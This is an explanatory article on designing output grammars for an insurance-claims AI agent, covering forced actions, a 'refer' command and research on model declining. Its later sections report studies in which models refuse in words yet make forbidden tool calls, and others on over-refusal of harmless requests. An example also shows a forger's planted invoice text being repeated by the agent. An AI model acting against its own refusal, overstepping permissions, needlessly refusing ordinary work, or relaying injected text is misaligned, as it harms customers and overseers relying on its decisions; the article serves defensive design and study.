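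The claims language has no nesting, and its longest payment command takes 14 tokens, so truncation would require an unusually low token limit. If a command were truncated, the software might receive "approve(4417, 12". The fragment doesn't show why the output stopped, and if the parser added the missing bracket, the software would pay the customer 12.

JSON also permits spaces and line breaks between its elements, and models sometimes produce them until they reach the length limit. The documented explanations attribute this to inadequate prompts rather than reluctance to answer. OpenAI says that in its older JSON mode, a model may produce whitespace without end if no message tells it to write JSON. The interface therefore returns an error when the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation. FriendliAI (2026), which runs models for other companies, gives a similar account. After the opening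 brace, a vague prompt does little to make any particular field name likely, and the mask still allows whitespace because it is valid.

The developers of Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding, described a different cause of endless whitespace on GitHub in 2024. A small model that has written 12 spaces of indentation may give a high probability to a thirteenth, then a fourteenth, and never stop. The developers changed the default grammar to allow at most one space. vLLM has an option that removes optional whitespace altogether. None of these explanations involves a refusal, so a builder shouldn't count endless whitespace as one.

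Empty and placeholder values are more deliberate. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty parameters, or a fixed sentence, when the input doesn't suit the task. The claims grammar accidentally allows something similar, because an amount can be any number of one to five digits, including zero. A model might write approve(4417, 0) to avoid paying, but the software would probably record the claim as settled. The customer would in effect be rejected without a reason.

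Placeholders are even harder to recognise when a field accepts only listed values. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract data from images, tells them to put "#" in a required text field if the information is missing, and to use the first listed value if the field has a fixed list and no declared default. A reader can recognise "#" as a placeholder, but the first reason in the claims grammar is not_covered. Under the same rule, the insurer's records would show a rejection with no readable reason as a claim that the policy didn't cover.

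Empty output can also be misleading. In Usman's test with enforced forms, one version of Google's Gemma 4 produced empty output in 35 of 40 trials, which looked like abstention. But it also produced empty output for posts with readable replies, so Usman attributed the behaviour to an incompatibility between the model and the grammar.

A free-text field lets the model say what it doesn't know. Usman also gave GPT-5.5 records of support calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, the model invented the customer's mood, because that field accepted only listed values. It never invented the required quotation, and instead wrote "no quote available" in the text field. The claims grammar has no free-text field. If the insurer allowed any text as a reason, the model could write reject(4417, "I cannot tell whether this invoice is genuine"), but the software would close the claim anyway, so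 the model would still have no way to decline.

A grammar can also block a way to decline that the builder intended to allow. Suppose the insurer gives the agent a separate tool for contacting a claims handler, but applies a JSON schema to the whole output. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that such a schema blocks the tags that some models use to open a tool call. The tool would appear in the prompt, but a model that needs those tags could never call it.

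### Checks before execution

A forced command does no damage until something acts on it. The payment software could check each command first and block any approval above 10,000. That would stop an unauthorised payment on the claim for 40,000, but the model would still have no acceptable command. If the software ran the model again after the error, the model might output a rejection, which would pass the check. For the suspicious invoice, approve(4417, 1280) has a real claim number and a permitted amount, so an automatic check would not catch it.

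Human approval covers more cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives several examples, including OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. Another is Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask for simple approval or return control to a person who changes the details. If someone reviews every command and can stop it, the software no longer executes whatever the model outputs, so the argument that the grammar forces a harmful action fails.

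In practice, this depends on how carefully people review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The rate is probably high partly because most requests are for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also takes it as a sign that review can become a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% approved more and 35% less. The study's data on review comments suggest that habit explains the rise better than well-founded trust does.

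Reviewers also need to see the evidence for an action. In an experiment on approving agents' actions, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing people the evidence at all. A forced command contains no evidence, so the insurer would have to attach the invoice to every approval request, just as it would for a referral.

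Reviewing every command is expensive, and the Singapore Consensus cites a proposal from Microsoft to send people only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. Under that proposal, the software would have no reason to send claim 4417 to anyone, because the payment is small and nothing in the command shows that the model would have declined. The insurer could have a person check all 1,000 claims to find the 18 forced actions, but that person would be doing most of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

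## Writing a way to decline into the grammar

The insurer doesn't need a person to check all 1,000 claims if the agent can pick out the ones it shouldn't decide. The agent can refer those claims with a third command, refer(claim, reason), which makes no payment, keeps the claim open and puts it in a person's queue. The grammar rule for this command is a refusal production, which is a rule whose output is a refusal or abstention instead of a domain action.

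```
command   →  "approve(" claim ", " amount ")"
          |  "reject("  claim ", " reason ")"
          |  "refer("   claim ", " referral ")"
claim     →  four digits
amount    →  one to five digits, the first not 0
reason    →  "not_covered" | "lapsed" | "duplicate" | "forged"
referral  →  "invoice_unclear" | "improper_instruction" | "no_command_fits"
          |  "detail_missing" | "over_limit" | "report_due"
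```

The referral reasons cover the six kinds of "I can't" that the software must distinguish. They are separate from the rejection reasons, so anyone reading the log can tell a decision, such as "forged", from an inability to decide, such as "invoice_unclear". The rule for amounts now excludes zero, because an agent that can refer a claim doesn't need to write approve(4417, 0).

The same rules take more space as a JSON schema:

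```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "command": { "anyOf": [
      { "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "name":   { "type": "string", "enum": ["approve"] },
          "claim":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$" },
          "amount": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[1-9][0-9]{0,4}$" } },
        "required": ["name", "claim", "amount"],
        "additionalProperties": false },
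      { "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "name":   { "type": "string", "enum": ["reject"] },
          "claim":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$" },
          "reason": { "type": "string",
            "enum": ["not_covered", "lapsed", "duplicate", "forged"] } },
        "required": ["name", "claim", "reason"],
        "additionalProperties": false },
      { "type": "object",
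        "properties": {
          "name":   { "type": "string", "enum": ["refer"] },
          "claim":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$" },
          "reason": { "type": "string",
            "enum": ["invoice_unclear", "improper_instruction",
                     "no_command_fits", "detail_missing",
                     "over_limit", "report_due"] } },
        "required": ["name", "claim", "reason"],
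        "additionalProperties": false } ] } },
  "required": ["command"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

The keyword "anyOf" creates a union, so the value must fit one of the listed schemas. The union sits inside an outer object with a single field, "command", because OpenAI requires the root of a schema to be an object, not a union. Developers can easily run into this limit with Zod, a JavaScript library for describing data, because listing the three commands as alternatives produces a union at the root.

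### Four forms of the option

Besides adding a separate branch, builders let the model decline by adding "none" to a list of tools, allowing empty fields, or asking for a status before the action.

| Form | Output for claim 4417 | What the model can express | What the software must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate branch in a union | `{"command": {"name": "refer", "claim": "4417", "reason": "invoice_unclear"}}` | Someone else should decide, and why | The name of the command |
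| "None" in a list of tool names | `{"tool": "none"}` | No listed tool should run | The value "none", before it looks for arguments |
| Null for each field | `{"claim": "4417", "amount": null, "reason": null}` | These values are missing | Every field, and which fields are filled together |
| Status field before the action | `{"status": "invoice_unclear", "action": null}` | Whether the model can decide, and if not, why | That the status and the action agree |

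"None" suits a program that only chooses among tools, like the one Lee tested. The answer doesn't include a reason, so a withdrawn claim and a suspicious invoice would go to the same queue.

Nulls are harder to interpret because they already have another use. OpenAI requires every field to be present and suggests allowing null where a field may not apply. In the claims form, a rejection would therefore have a null amount, and an approval would have a null reason. Two nulls could mean that the model declines, but the schema also permits both an amount and a reason, which makes no sense. Empty values can also hide a technical fault. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* describes models that couldn't search for information they needed because the schema blocked their tool calls. Some returned empty lists for "recommendations" and "key_findings", which a caller could easily read as a search that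 found nothing.

If the status field comes first, the model must commit to whether it can decide, and only then writes the action. OpenAI's outputs follow the order of fields in the schema. Anthropic's put required fields before optional ones, so an optional status would come after a required action, when the model has already chosen.

Even when the fields are in the right order, a status doesn't constrain what follows unless the grammar links the two. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a model to begin each free-text response with a special token marking it as a refusal or an answer. A judging model counted 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refusal token as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with the answer token as refusals. Some of the mismatches were reasonable, such as a disclaimer that the model has no opinions followed by a summary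 of the science. But a mixed response like `{"status": "invoice_unclear", "action": "approve"}` is useless to payment software. A union prevents such responses by giving each status its own branch.

A status field can also change which output the decoder picks. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to approve, 0.3 to reject and 0.4 to refer. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely allowed token, would refer the claim. If the first field instead records whether the model is ready to decide, and the probabilities carry over, "ready" gets 0.6 and the claim is approved or rejected. The probabilities would probably shift with the new field, but the example gives a reason to test this form on claims where approve and reject have similar probabilities.

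Providers' limits also affect the choice. Anthropic allows 16 parameters with union types per request, counted across all strict schemas, because they exponentially increase the computation needed to compile the grammar. The separate-branch schema uses one of the 16 regardless of how many commands it lists, while a form in which every field may be null uses one per field. Fields can be made optional instead, but the limit is 24, and each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. A builder can avoid both limits by defining approve, reject and refer as three of the 20 strict tools Anthropic allows.

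### Turning back after the first word

In the extended grammar, the model can choose `refer` only as its first word. Suppose it begins with `approve(4417,` and then, when it reaches the amount, gives a high probability to a remark that the invoice total doesn't match the items. The mask allows only digits there, so the model approves a payment even though `refer` exists for this problem.

Constrained decoding guarantees that every partial output w has some continuation v that makes wv a valid command. Letting the model decline at any point before it finishes a command requires the stronger guarantee that every w has some v for which wv is in D, the set of valid commands that decline.

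The claims grammar fails this test in 20 of its 29 unfinished states, counting each word, digit, bracket and reason as one token and keeping separate states for the three commands. Refer is reachable from the start and from the eight states inside a referral, but not from the 20 inside an approval or a rejection. A program can check this by following the permitted transitions from each state. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a smaller check of the same kind, in which the opening of a tool call was blocked in all three representative states of a JSON grammar.

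One remedy is a cancel token that the grammar allows in each of those 20 states, and after which it allows only a referral. The model could then write:

```
approve(4417, 12 cancel refer(4417, invoice_unclear)
```

This adds only one state and 21 transitions to the machine, one from each of the 20 existing states to the new one and one from there into a referral. The bigger change is to the payment software, which must wait for the whole output and ignore everything before "cancel". A parser that searched for the first valid-looking payment might send the customer 12. Accidental cancellations also add up, because the model can cancel at every step. If "cancel" had a 1% probability at each of the 11 steps after "approve" in approve(4417, 1280), the agent would abandon about 10% of the payments it should make.

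Cancelling is more complicated in JSON, because the model has to close every open bracket before the output is valid. *DConstrain* (2026) points out that different stacks of open brackets need different closing sequences, so a finite-state machine needs a separate state for each stack. With two kinds of bracket and OpenAI's limit of ten levels of nesting, there are 2,047 possible stacks. A pushdown automaton doesn't need a state for each stack, but the model still has to write the closing brackets.

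A simpler design for JSON puts a required field at the end of every command, with the values "execute" and "refer". The model can then decline at the end of any command it has started, but it has to finish the command first, and the software must not act before the last field arrives. OpenAI lets applications read fields while the model is still writing them, so an application that paid as soon as it saw an amount would pay before the model could decline. The model also predicts the last field from text that includes the nearly complete payment, which may make "execute" more likely, and declining can still be very improbable even though the grammar allows it.

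### Getting the model to use refer

Before the insurer added "refer" to the grammar, blocking turned the model's probabilities for claim 4417 into 0.75 for approve and 0.25 for reject. Originally, the model had put 0.96 on words that begin a decline. Suppose 0.01 of that was on "refer".

| First word | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| reject | 0.01 | 0.2 |
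| refer | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Any other word that begins a decline | 0.95 | 0 |

With greedy decoding, the model still approves the claim, so the new command changes nothing. With random sampling, it would refer the claim one time in five. This would reduce the expected loss only from 640 to 522, using the earlier figures of 640 for a forced decision and 50 for a handler's time. Without the grammar, the model would almost always decline in its own words, but the grammar permits only the one word that the builder happened to choose.

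The model has to learn, from its instructions or its training, that `refer` is how it declines. Greedy decoding picks `refer` as soon as its probability exceeds 0.03, only about a thirtieth of the 0.96 that the model already gives to declining. If an instruction moved half of that 0.96 to `refer`, the share of `refer` after blocking would be 0.48/0.52, or 92%.

The wording of the instruction seems to matter. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models abstain. On questions it had reliably solved before, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, 33% when the prompt also included an instruction to abstain if uncertain, and 9% when the instruction was to abstain if no listed option was valid. Changing the stated penalty for a wrong choice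 made little difference. Kim and Jung used prompts without a mask, and their questions had no right option, whereas on claim 4417 one of the commands is right but the model can't identify it. The result is still a reason to describe the situations that call for refer, such as an invoice that could be forged or badly scanned, rather than make a general request to refer when unsure.

Words inside the schema can also act as instructions. In Le's experiments, the field for the model's working was renamed to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. The decoder writes a field's name before its value, so the model predicts the value from text that includes the name. On the school mathematics problems, changing only the enforced name raised accuracy in five of seven models and lowered it in two. Putting the instruction only in the prompt's description of the schema raised accuracy in all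 seven, though one of the gains could have been chance. Llama 3.2 3B lost accuracy when only the enforced name changed, but scored eight points above its original score when the prompt used the new name as well.

Le tested only mathematics, so the results don't show that a particular field name will make a model decline more. Still, the mechanism suggests that builders could try naming a status field "can_decide_from_this_file" instead of "status", so that the model writes the question just before answering it. The prompt and the schema should use the same wording.

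The names of the other commands can also affect declining. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, renamed tools to suit each model. They showed the model a tool's description, sampled 32 names, and kept the one with the most close variants among the rest, on the theory that the model had seen such names often in training. In one test, the enforced list included "None", which kept its name. The other tools' new names raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of correct declining from 61% to 75% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 72% to 66%.

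A builder who can train the model has a more direct method. *GrammarRL* (2026) has the model generate outputs under the grammar, scores each complete output and updates the model from those scores. An insurer could reward the model for choosing refer on claims that experienced handlers would have wanted to see. This trains the model's choice among the three permitted commands, rather than its tendency to write an apology that the mask will block.

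Jain and colleagues' refusal token offers another option, because software can select it whenever its probability exceeds a set threshold, even when another token is more likely. A threshold of 0.1 would send claim 4417 to a person if applied after blocking, when refer has a probability of 0.2, but not if applied before blocking, when refer has a probability of 0.01. The threshold also makes the model refuse more requests that it should answer. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, the model refused 13% of harmless questions without a threshold and 23% with a threshold of 0.1.

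### Reason codes or free text

With a fixed list of reasons, the software can run the agent again when a report arrives, send a claim above the limit to a senior handler, and count how often each reason occurs. But the builder has to foresee the reasons. If the customer's photographs show two different cars, the closest code might be invoice_unclear, and the handler would start by examining the wrong document.

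Overlapping codes cause errors even when the list is complete. Jain and colleagues also trained separate refusal tokens for five kinds of request and could suppress most of them individually with little effect on the others. The exception was the token for requests that treat the model as a person, because many of those requests also fit another category. A model might decline to recommend shares because it lacks current prices, it can't see the user's portfolio, or financial advice could be unsafe. An insurer with both "invoice_unclear" and "possible_forgery" codes would have the same problem with claim 4417.

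Anthropic's warning about changed capitalization applies to reason codes too. The change typically comes after a space, so codes joined by underscores are probably safer, and the software should ignore case when comparing codes.

With a free-text reason, the claims agent could report that the letterhead is blurred and the items add up to less than the total. That would save the handler time, but it reopens the text channel that the grammar had closed. Choosing one of six codes conveys at most 2.6 bits, while 40 unconstrained tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 680. Some of that text may come from the claim file. A forger could print "already verified by head office" on the invoice, and the agent might repeat it in its reason. A handler or another AI agent would then take it for the claims agent's own finding. The agent could also copy a customer's medical details into a log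 that many employees can read.

Developers don't agree on how strict to be. For TypeChat, its library for turning requests in ordinary language into structured data, Microsoft recommends giving models some flexibility by using text fields instead of fixed values. That makes sense for a coffee order, where a mistake costs a few dollars. For the claims agent, requiring a code and allowing a short note beside it would be safer. The software would choose the queue from the code alone and show the handler the note, marked as unverified. Anthropic's schemas don't support a maximum text length, so with that provider the software would have to shorten long notes itself.

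### Earlier versions of the idea

TypeChat also shows that developers were building refusal productions before most current agents existed. Microsoft advises developers to include an "escape hatch", using the example of a coffee-shop bot whose customer asks for "two tall trees". If the schema contains only drinks and food, the bot may order two tall lattes without mentioning the change. With an "unknown" category, the bot can put the phrase there instead. Microsoft reports that this greatly reduces invented answers, but gives no figures. A talk on TypeChat at the 2023 AI Engineer Summit made the same point about unsupported requests.

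The coffee-shop schema, which ServiceStack's *Modelling TypeChat's CoffeeShop in .NET* reproduces, applies the option to each item separately. Each entry in the cart is either a product or unknown text, and according to a comment in the schema, the unknown type is for items that match nothing else. A customer who orders a latte and two tall trees can therefore get the latte while the bot asks about the trees. The claims language has no partial decline, because the whole claim has to go to a person even if only one item on a ten-item invoice is doubtful.

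Voice assistants had a similar device earlier. They sort what a person says into a fixed list of intents, such as playing music or setting a timer, each of which starts particular software. Amazon's Alexa and Google's Dialogflow both let developers define a fallback intent for speech that matches nothing else, and the assistant then usually asks the person to rephrase. Dialogflow selects the fallback when no other intent scores above a threshold, so the fallback doesn't need a high score itself. The threshold on refer is similar but applies to refer's own probability.

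Research on text-to-SQL comes closest to the claims agent's problem. Text-to-SQL systems translate a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and SQL has no query that means "this database can't answer that." If a hospital doesn't record whether patients smoke, a system asked for the number of smokers might count some other column, or return zero, which looks like a real answer. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a benchmark on this problem, cites a 2020 benchmark for classifying the intention behind a question and a 2023 method for handling ambiguous and unknown questions.

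Later tests made declining part of the task. The EHRSQL 2024 benchmark on hospital records includes unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is to abstain. *M3* (2025) tried a system on 100 of them. The system abstained on 69, and in 12 cases it based its answer on a query that misinterpreted the database. In the benchmark of *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), about half of the tasks have no correct query, and the right response is a clarification, an abstention or a refusal. The usual scoring method can't score these responses because it compares queries or their results with a correct one.

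### Will the agent refer too much?

The obvious objection to `refer` is that it lets the agent avoid hard decisions. An agent that referred every claim would never pay a forger, but the insurer would have paid a lot for a system that only forwards files.

Training can cause this. Jain and colleagues taught a model to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know. When the training data contained only refusals of that kind, the model also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from about zero. Adding an equal number of similar questions that the model should answer prevented the increase. An insurer that trains its agent on blurred invoices should therefore include some that are still legible enough to pay.

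A test's scoring can also encourage agents to decline too often. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) gives one point for a correct answer or a correct refusal, zero for a needless refusal, and −λ for a wrong answer or for answering an unanswerable question. If an agent has probability c of answering an answerable question correctly, its expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c). It should therefore answer only when c is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 91% when λ is 10. If every question is answerable and λ is 10, an agent that answers them all and gets 80% right averages −1.2 points, while one that always refuses averages zero. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports correct answers, refusals and wrong answers separately, so a single score doesn't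 hide this difference.

An insurer can compare the costs directly. On claim 4417, a wrong decision costs 1,280 and a referral costs 50, so the agent should refer whenever the probability of a mistake is above 50/1,280, or about 4%. A handler who sees many genuine invoices among the referrals might conclude that the agent refers too often, even though the referrals save money. On a claim for 90, the threshold would be 56%. Choosing at random between approving and rejecting is wrong only half the time, so the agent should never refer such a claim merely because it is unsure.

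The insurer can also afford a fair number of needless referrals. Suppose all 18 forced actions in the earlier example of 1,000 claims resemble claim 4417. Referring them would save 590 each, or 10,620 in total, enough to pay for 212 needless referrals at 50 each. If the agent refers more than that, the insurer will see the queue grow and can adjust the instructions or the threshold, but it gets no such warning of forced actions.

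## Whether models use the option to decline

Those savings depend on the agent choosing `refer` for the right claims. Lee tested how a mask affects this choice when the grammar always includes a way to decline. Earlier research cited by Lee found that asking models for a format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by only about 1.6 more points on average. That research excluded tool calls, where a grammar limits which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them.

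Lee's models worked as routers that were given a request and ten tools and had to name the tool that suited the request or answer "None". Lee drew 200 requests from MetaTool, a public benchmark that shows each request with two lists of tools, only one of which includes a suitable tool. This gave 200 items with a suitable tool and 200 without one. Lee calls a correct "None" an abstention, though at the claims desk it would count as infeasibility, because no command fits.

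Lee tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model received the requests in English and in Korean translation. Lee ran each request five times per condition in each language, under three conditions, for 36,000 responses in total.

### Separating the mask from the stopping point

The prompt was identical in all three conditions and told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. Only the decoding differed:

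- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens without a mask.
- **Short:** there was still no mask, but the output stopped at the end of the first line.
- **Constrained:** the output was one line, and the mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

A grammar blocks tokens and also ends the output as soon as the answer is complete, which leaves the model no room to explain itself or reach its answer gradually. The short condition is included to separate these two effects, which an experiment with only the free and constrained conditions can't do. The free condition is still needed to measure the damage done by stopping early.

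In Korean, the smallest model correctly answered "None" on 64% of the items that needed no tool when it could write freely, on 44% when its output stopped after one line, and on 63.5% with the mask. Stopping after one line lowered the score by 20 points, and the mask raised it by 19.5. Either comparison with the masked result would be misleading on its own, since the free result would suggest that the mask had almost no effect and the one-line result would suggest that it made the model much better at declining.

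| Model and language | Correct "None", free | Correct "None", short | Correct "None", constrained | Correct tool, free | Correct tool, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | 30.9% | 41.0% |
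| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 6.0% | 68.7% |

Compared with free generation, the grammar changed the rate of correct "None" answers by between −29.5 and +1.5 points. Four of the six changes were clear losses, and the other two were too small to distinguish from zero. The rate of correct tool choices rose in all six cases. Lee had expected the grammar to reduce abstentions more in Korean than in English, but it didn't.

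The 4B model's large gains come mostly from format. When it could write freely, it often named several tools, which Lee's scoring counted as wrong. Stopping its output after the first line, without any mask, raised its English score from 12.9% to 66.6%. The change in the two smaller models is more worrying. On items that needed no tool, the share of their outputs that named one was 17 to 24 percentage points higher in the constrained condition than in the free one, even though "None" was available in both.

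Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often declining is right. When half the items needed a tool and half did not, the grammar raised overall accuracy by 7.7 points on average. For the 1.7B model in English, though, it raised accuracy by 11.2 points on items that needed a tool and lowered it by 26.5 points on the others, so it would lower overall accuracy if more than about 30% of requests needed no tool. That threshold is lower if a wrong action does more harm than a needless "None", as it does for the insurer on claim 4417.

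### What the mask repaired

Adding the mask to the short condition turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. Lee found that 545 of these outputs had previously contained no readable answer, only text that named neither a tool nor "None", and the other 153 had contained a readable but wrong answer. In no case had the model already made the right decision but been marked wrong because of how the scorer parsed its output.

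Lee concludes that the mask repairs output without improving judgement. The accuracy figures in the table imply that, while repairing those 698 answers, the mask also turned 1,176 correct abstentions into wrong tool choices. A similar mask on the claims agent might help by turning a rambling paragraph about the letterhead into `refer`, but it might also make the agent pay some claims it would have declined.

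These results come from small models, one program for running them and one grammar engine. Lee warns against applying the numbers to other engines without measuring again. The models also received the prompt as plain text to continue, not in the chat format that most products use. In a separate check without a mask, the chat format reduced unreadable outputs from between 9% and 65% to less than 2%. In an ordinary product, a mask would therefore have far fewer outputs to repair. Lee didn't test the mask with the chat format, so the number of abstentions it would break there is unknown.

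Lee's prompts also encouraged declining more than most prompts would. Every item that needed no tool came with two worked examples answered "None", while the items that needed a tool had no such examples. This doesn't affect the comparison between conditions, which used the same prompts, but a model without those examples might choose "None" less often.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can decline most fully when it can write prose. Several studies from 2026 gave models tools but also let them answer in prose, with no grammar forcing a tool call, and tested whether they declined harmful requests. These tests concern refusal rather than doubt, so the closest example from the claims desk is the manager's instruction to reject an honest customer's claim, not claim 4417.

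In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matching requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was an ordinary chat message. Another made the same request of a model that had tools for tasks such as sending a wire transfer or changing a student's grade. Twenty small programs checked the model's tool calls for forbidden actions, such as a transfer without an approval ticket. They falsely flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

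The researchers then took the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and measured what share led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The last two columns below show how that share varied with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | With a neutral system prompt | With safety reminders |
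|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3 and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3 was more than twice as likely to carry out a request it had refused there. Command R's figure was low, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low figure doesn't show better judgement.

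Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The requests with tools mentioned the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the model's ability to act. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

A model can also refuse in writing and make a forbidden tool call in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026; not the similarly titled study of models' values) tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Most of the requests sought protected data, and many were deliberately manipulative. In one set of about 4,500 runs, the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of calling a tool. The model still combined a written refusal with a forbidden call in 219 of these runs, and all six models did this at least once. When the system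 prompt encouraged tool use instead, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that followed the last tool call, so some of these models may have retrieved the data before refusing to share it. A late refusal can still keep the results of a database query out of the answer, but it can't prevent a payment that has already been made.

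With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's advantage came mostly from making no calls, which is valuable when the request is harmful but would be a serious fault if an agent ignored ordinary claims.

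Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same contradiction within a single turn. They gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and a harmful request that included a link. Of the calls the models made, 33.6% came with a written refusal in the same turn. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B, which rarely called the tool, to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. Fetching a page does little damage by itself, so these figures are better evidence of poor coordination between a model's text and its tool calls than of resulting harm.

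The insurer's payment software reads only commands, so it would ignore such a refusal and make the payment. A grammar that permits exactly one command prevents the contradiction, since the agent can't both approve and refer the same claim. The grammar doesn't determine which command the agent will choose, and Lee's results suggest that a small model may choose to act.

### How tools in the prompt weaken refusal

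A model might act on a harmful request because the tools distract it from the harm, or because it recognises the harm and acts anyway. The difference matters to a builder because a model that already recognises the harm doesn't need more help recognising bad requests.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) moved eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from chat to tool use in steps, keeping the harmful requests the same. Refusals fell most in Llama 3.1 8B.

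| What the model received | Refusal rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| The request, with instructions to answer in prose | 94% |
| A system prompt describing an agent, but no tools | 96% |
| Visible tools, with instructions to answer in prose | 55% |
| The same, but with a system prompt that also called for tool use | 40% |
| Visible tools, with instructions to act | 10% |

Between the first and last rows, refusals fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. The system prompt had little effect without tools. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, even though the instructions were to answer in prose and the system prompt didn't call for tool use. The measurements aren't perfectly comparable, because another model judged the prose answers while a program checked for tool calls.

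Rodríguez and colleagues also studied the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for harmless chat requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, then scored requests with tools by how far their activations lay along it. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. In chat the range was 81% to 95%, so most of the information about harm was still present in the activations for requests with tools.

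At similar harm scores, the models refused far less often when they had tools than in chat. The difference was greatest for the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower. The models seemed to need a much stronger sign of harm to refuse to act than to refuse to talk. All of these tests had extended reasoning switched off where possible, so models that deliberate before acting might behave differently.

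Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, traced part of the problem to how prompts describe tools. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and measured how well the model's activations, scored along a direction taken from chat, separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The figures below give the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful request scored higher, where chance is 50%.

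| Prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 92.7% |
| Chat with a description of the agent's role | 93.3% |
| The same, with instructions for using tools | 89.1% |
| The same, with tool descriptions in a JSON schema | 74.0% |
| The same, with the tool descriptions rewritten as plain text | 88.5% |
| The same, with the JSON kept but its words replaced by nonsense | 77.6% |

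Rewriting the descriptions as plain text recovered most of the lost separation, although the model still had the information about what each tool did. Replacing the words with nonsense while keeping the JSON recovered little. Prompt length wasn't the main cause of the loss, since 91.6% of pairs were still ranked correctly with a chat prompt padded to the same length. Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same general pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat a schema as a cue to act.

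To test whether the format contributes to unsafe calls, they measured how the schema shifted Llama's activations and subtracted that shift as the model answered. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% of harmful requests, and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. Doubling the correction nearly eliminated harmful calls but made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

Gupta and colleagues had limited success with a similar intervention. They restored each model's refusal signal to its level in chat, which prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model made no call at all rather than a safer one. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than how safe the call is.

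Pan and colleagues propose having the same model judge whether a request would be unsafe to carry out before it sees the schema. The model first reads the request with plain-text descriptions of the tools. If it judges the request safe, the agent continues with its usual JSON. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. Asking the same question with the JSON descriptions raised it only to 45%.

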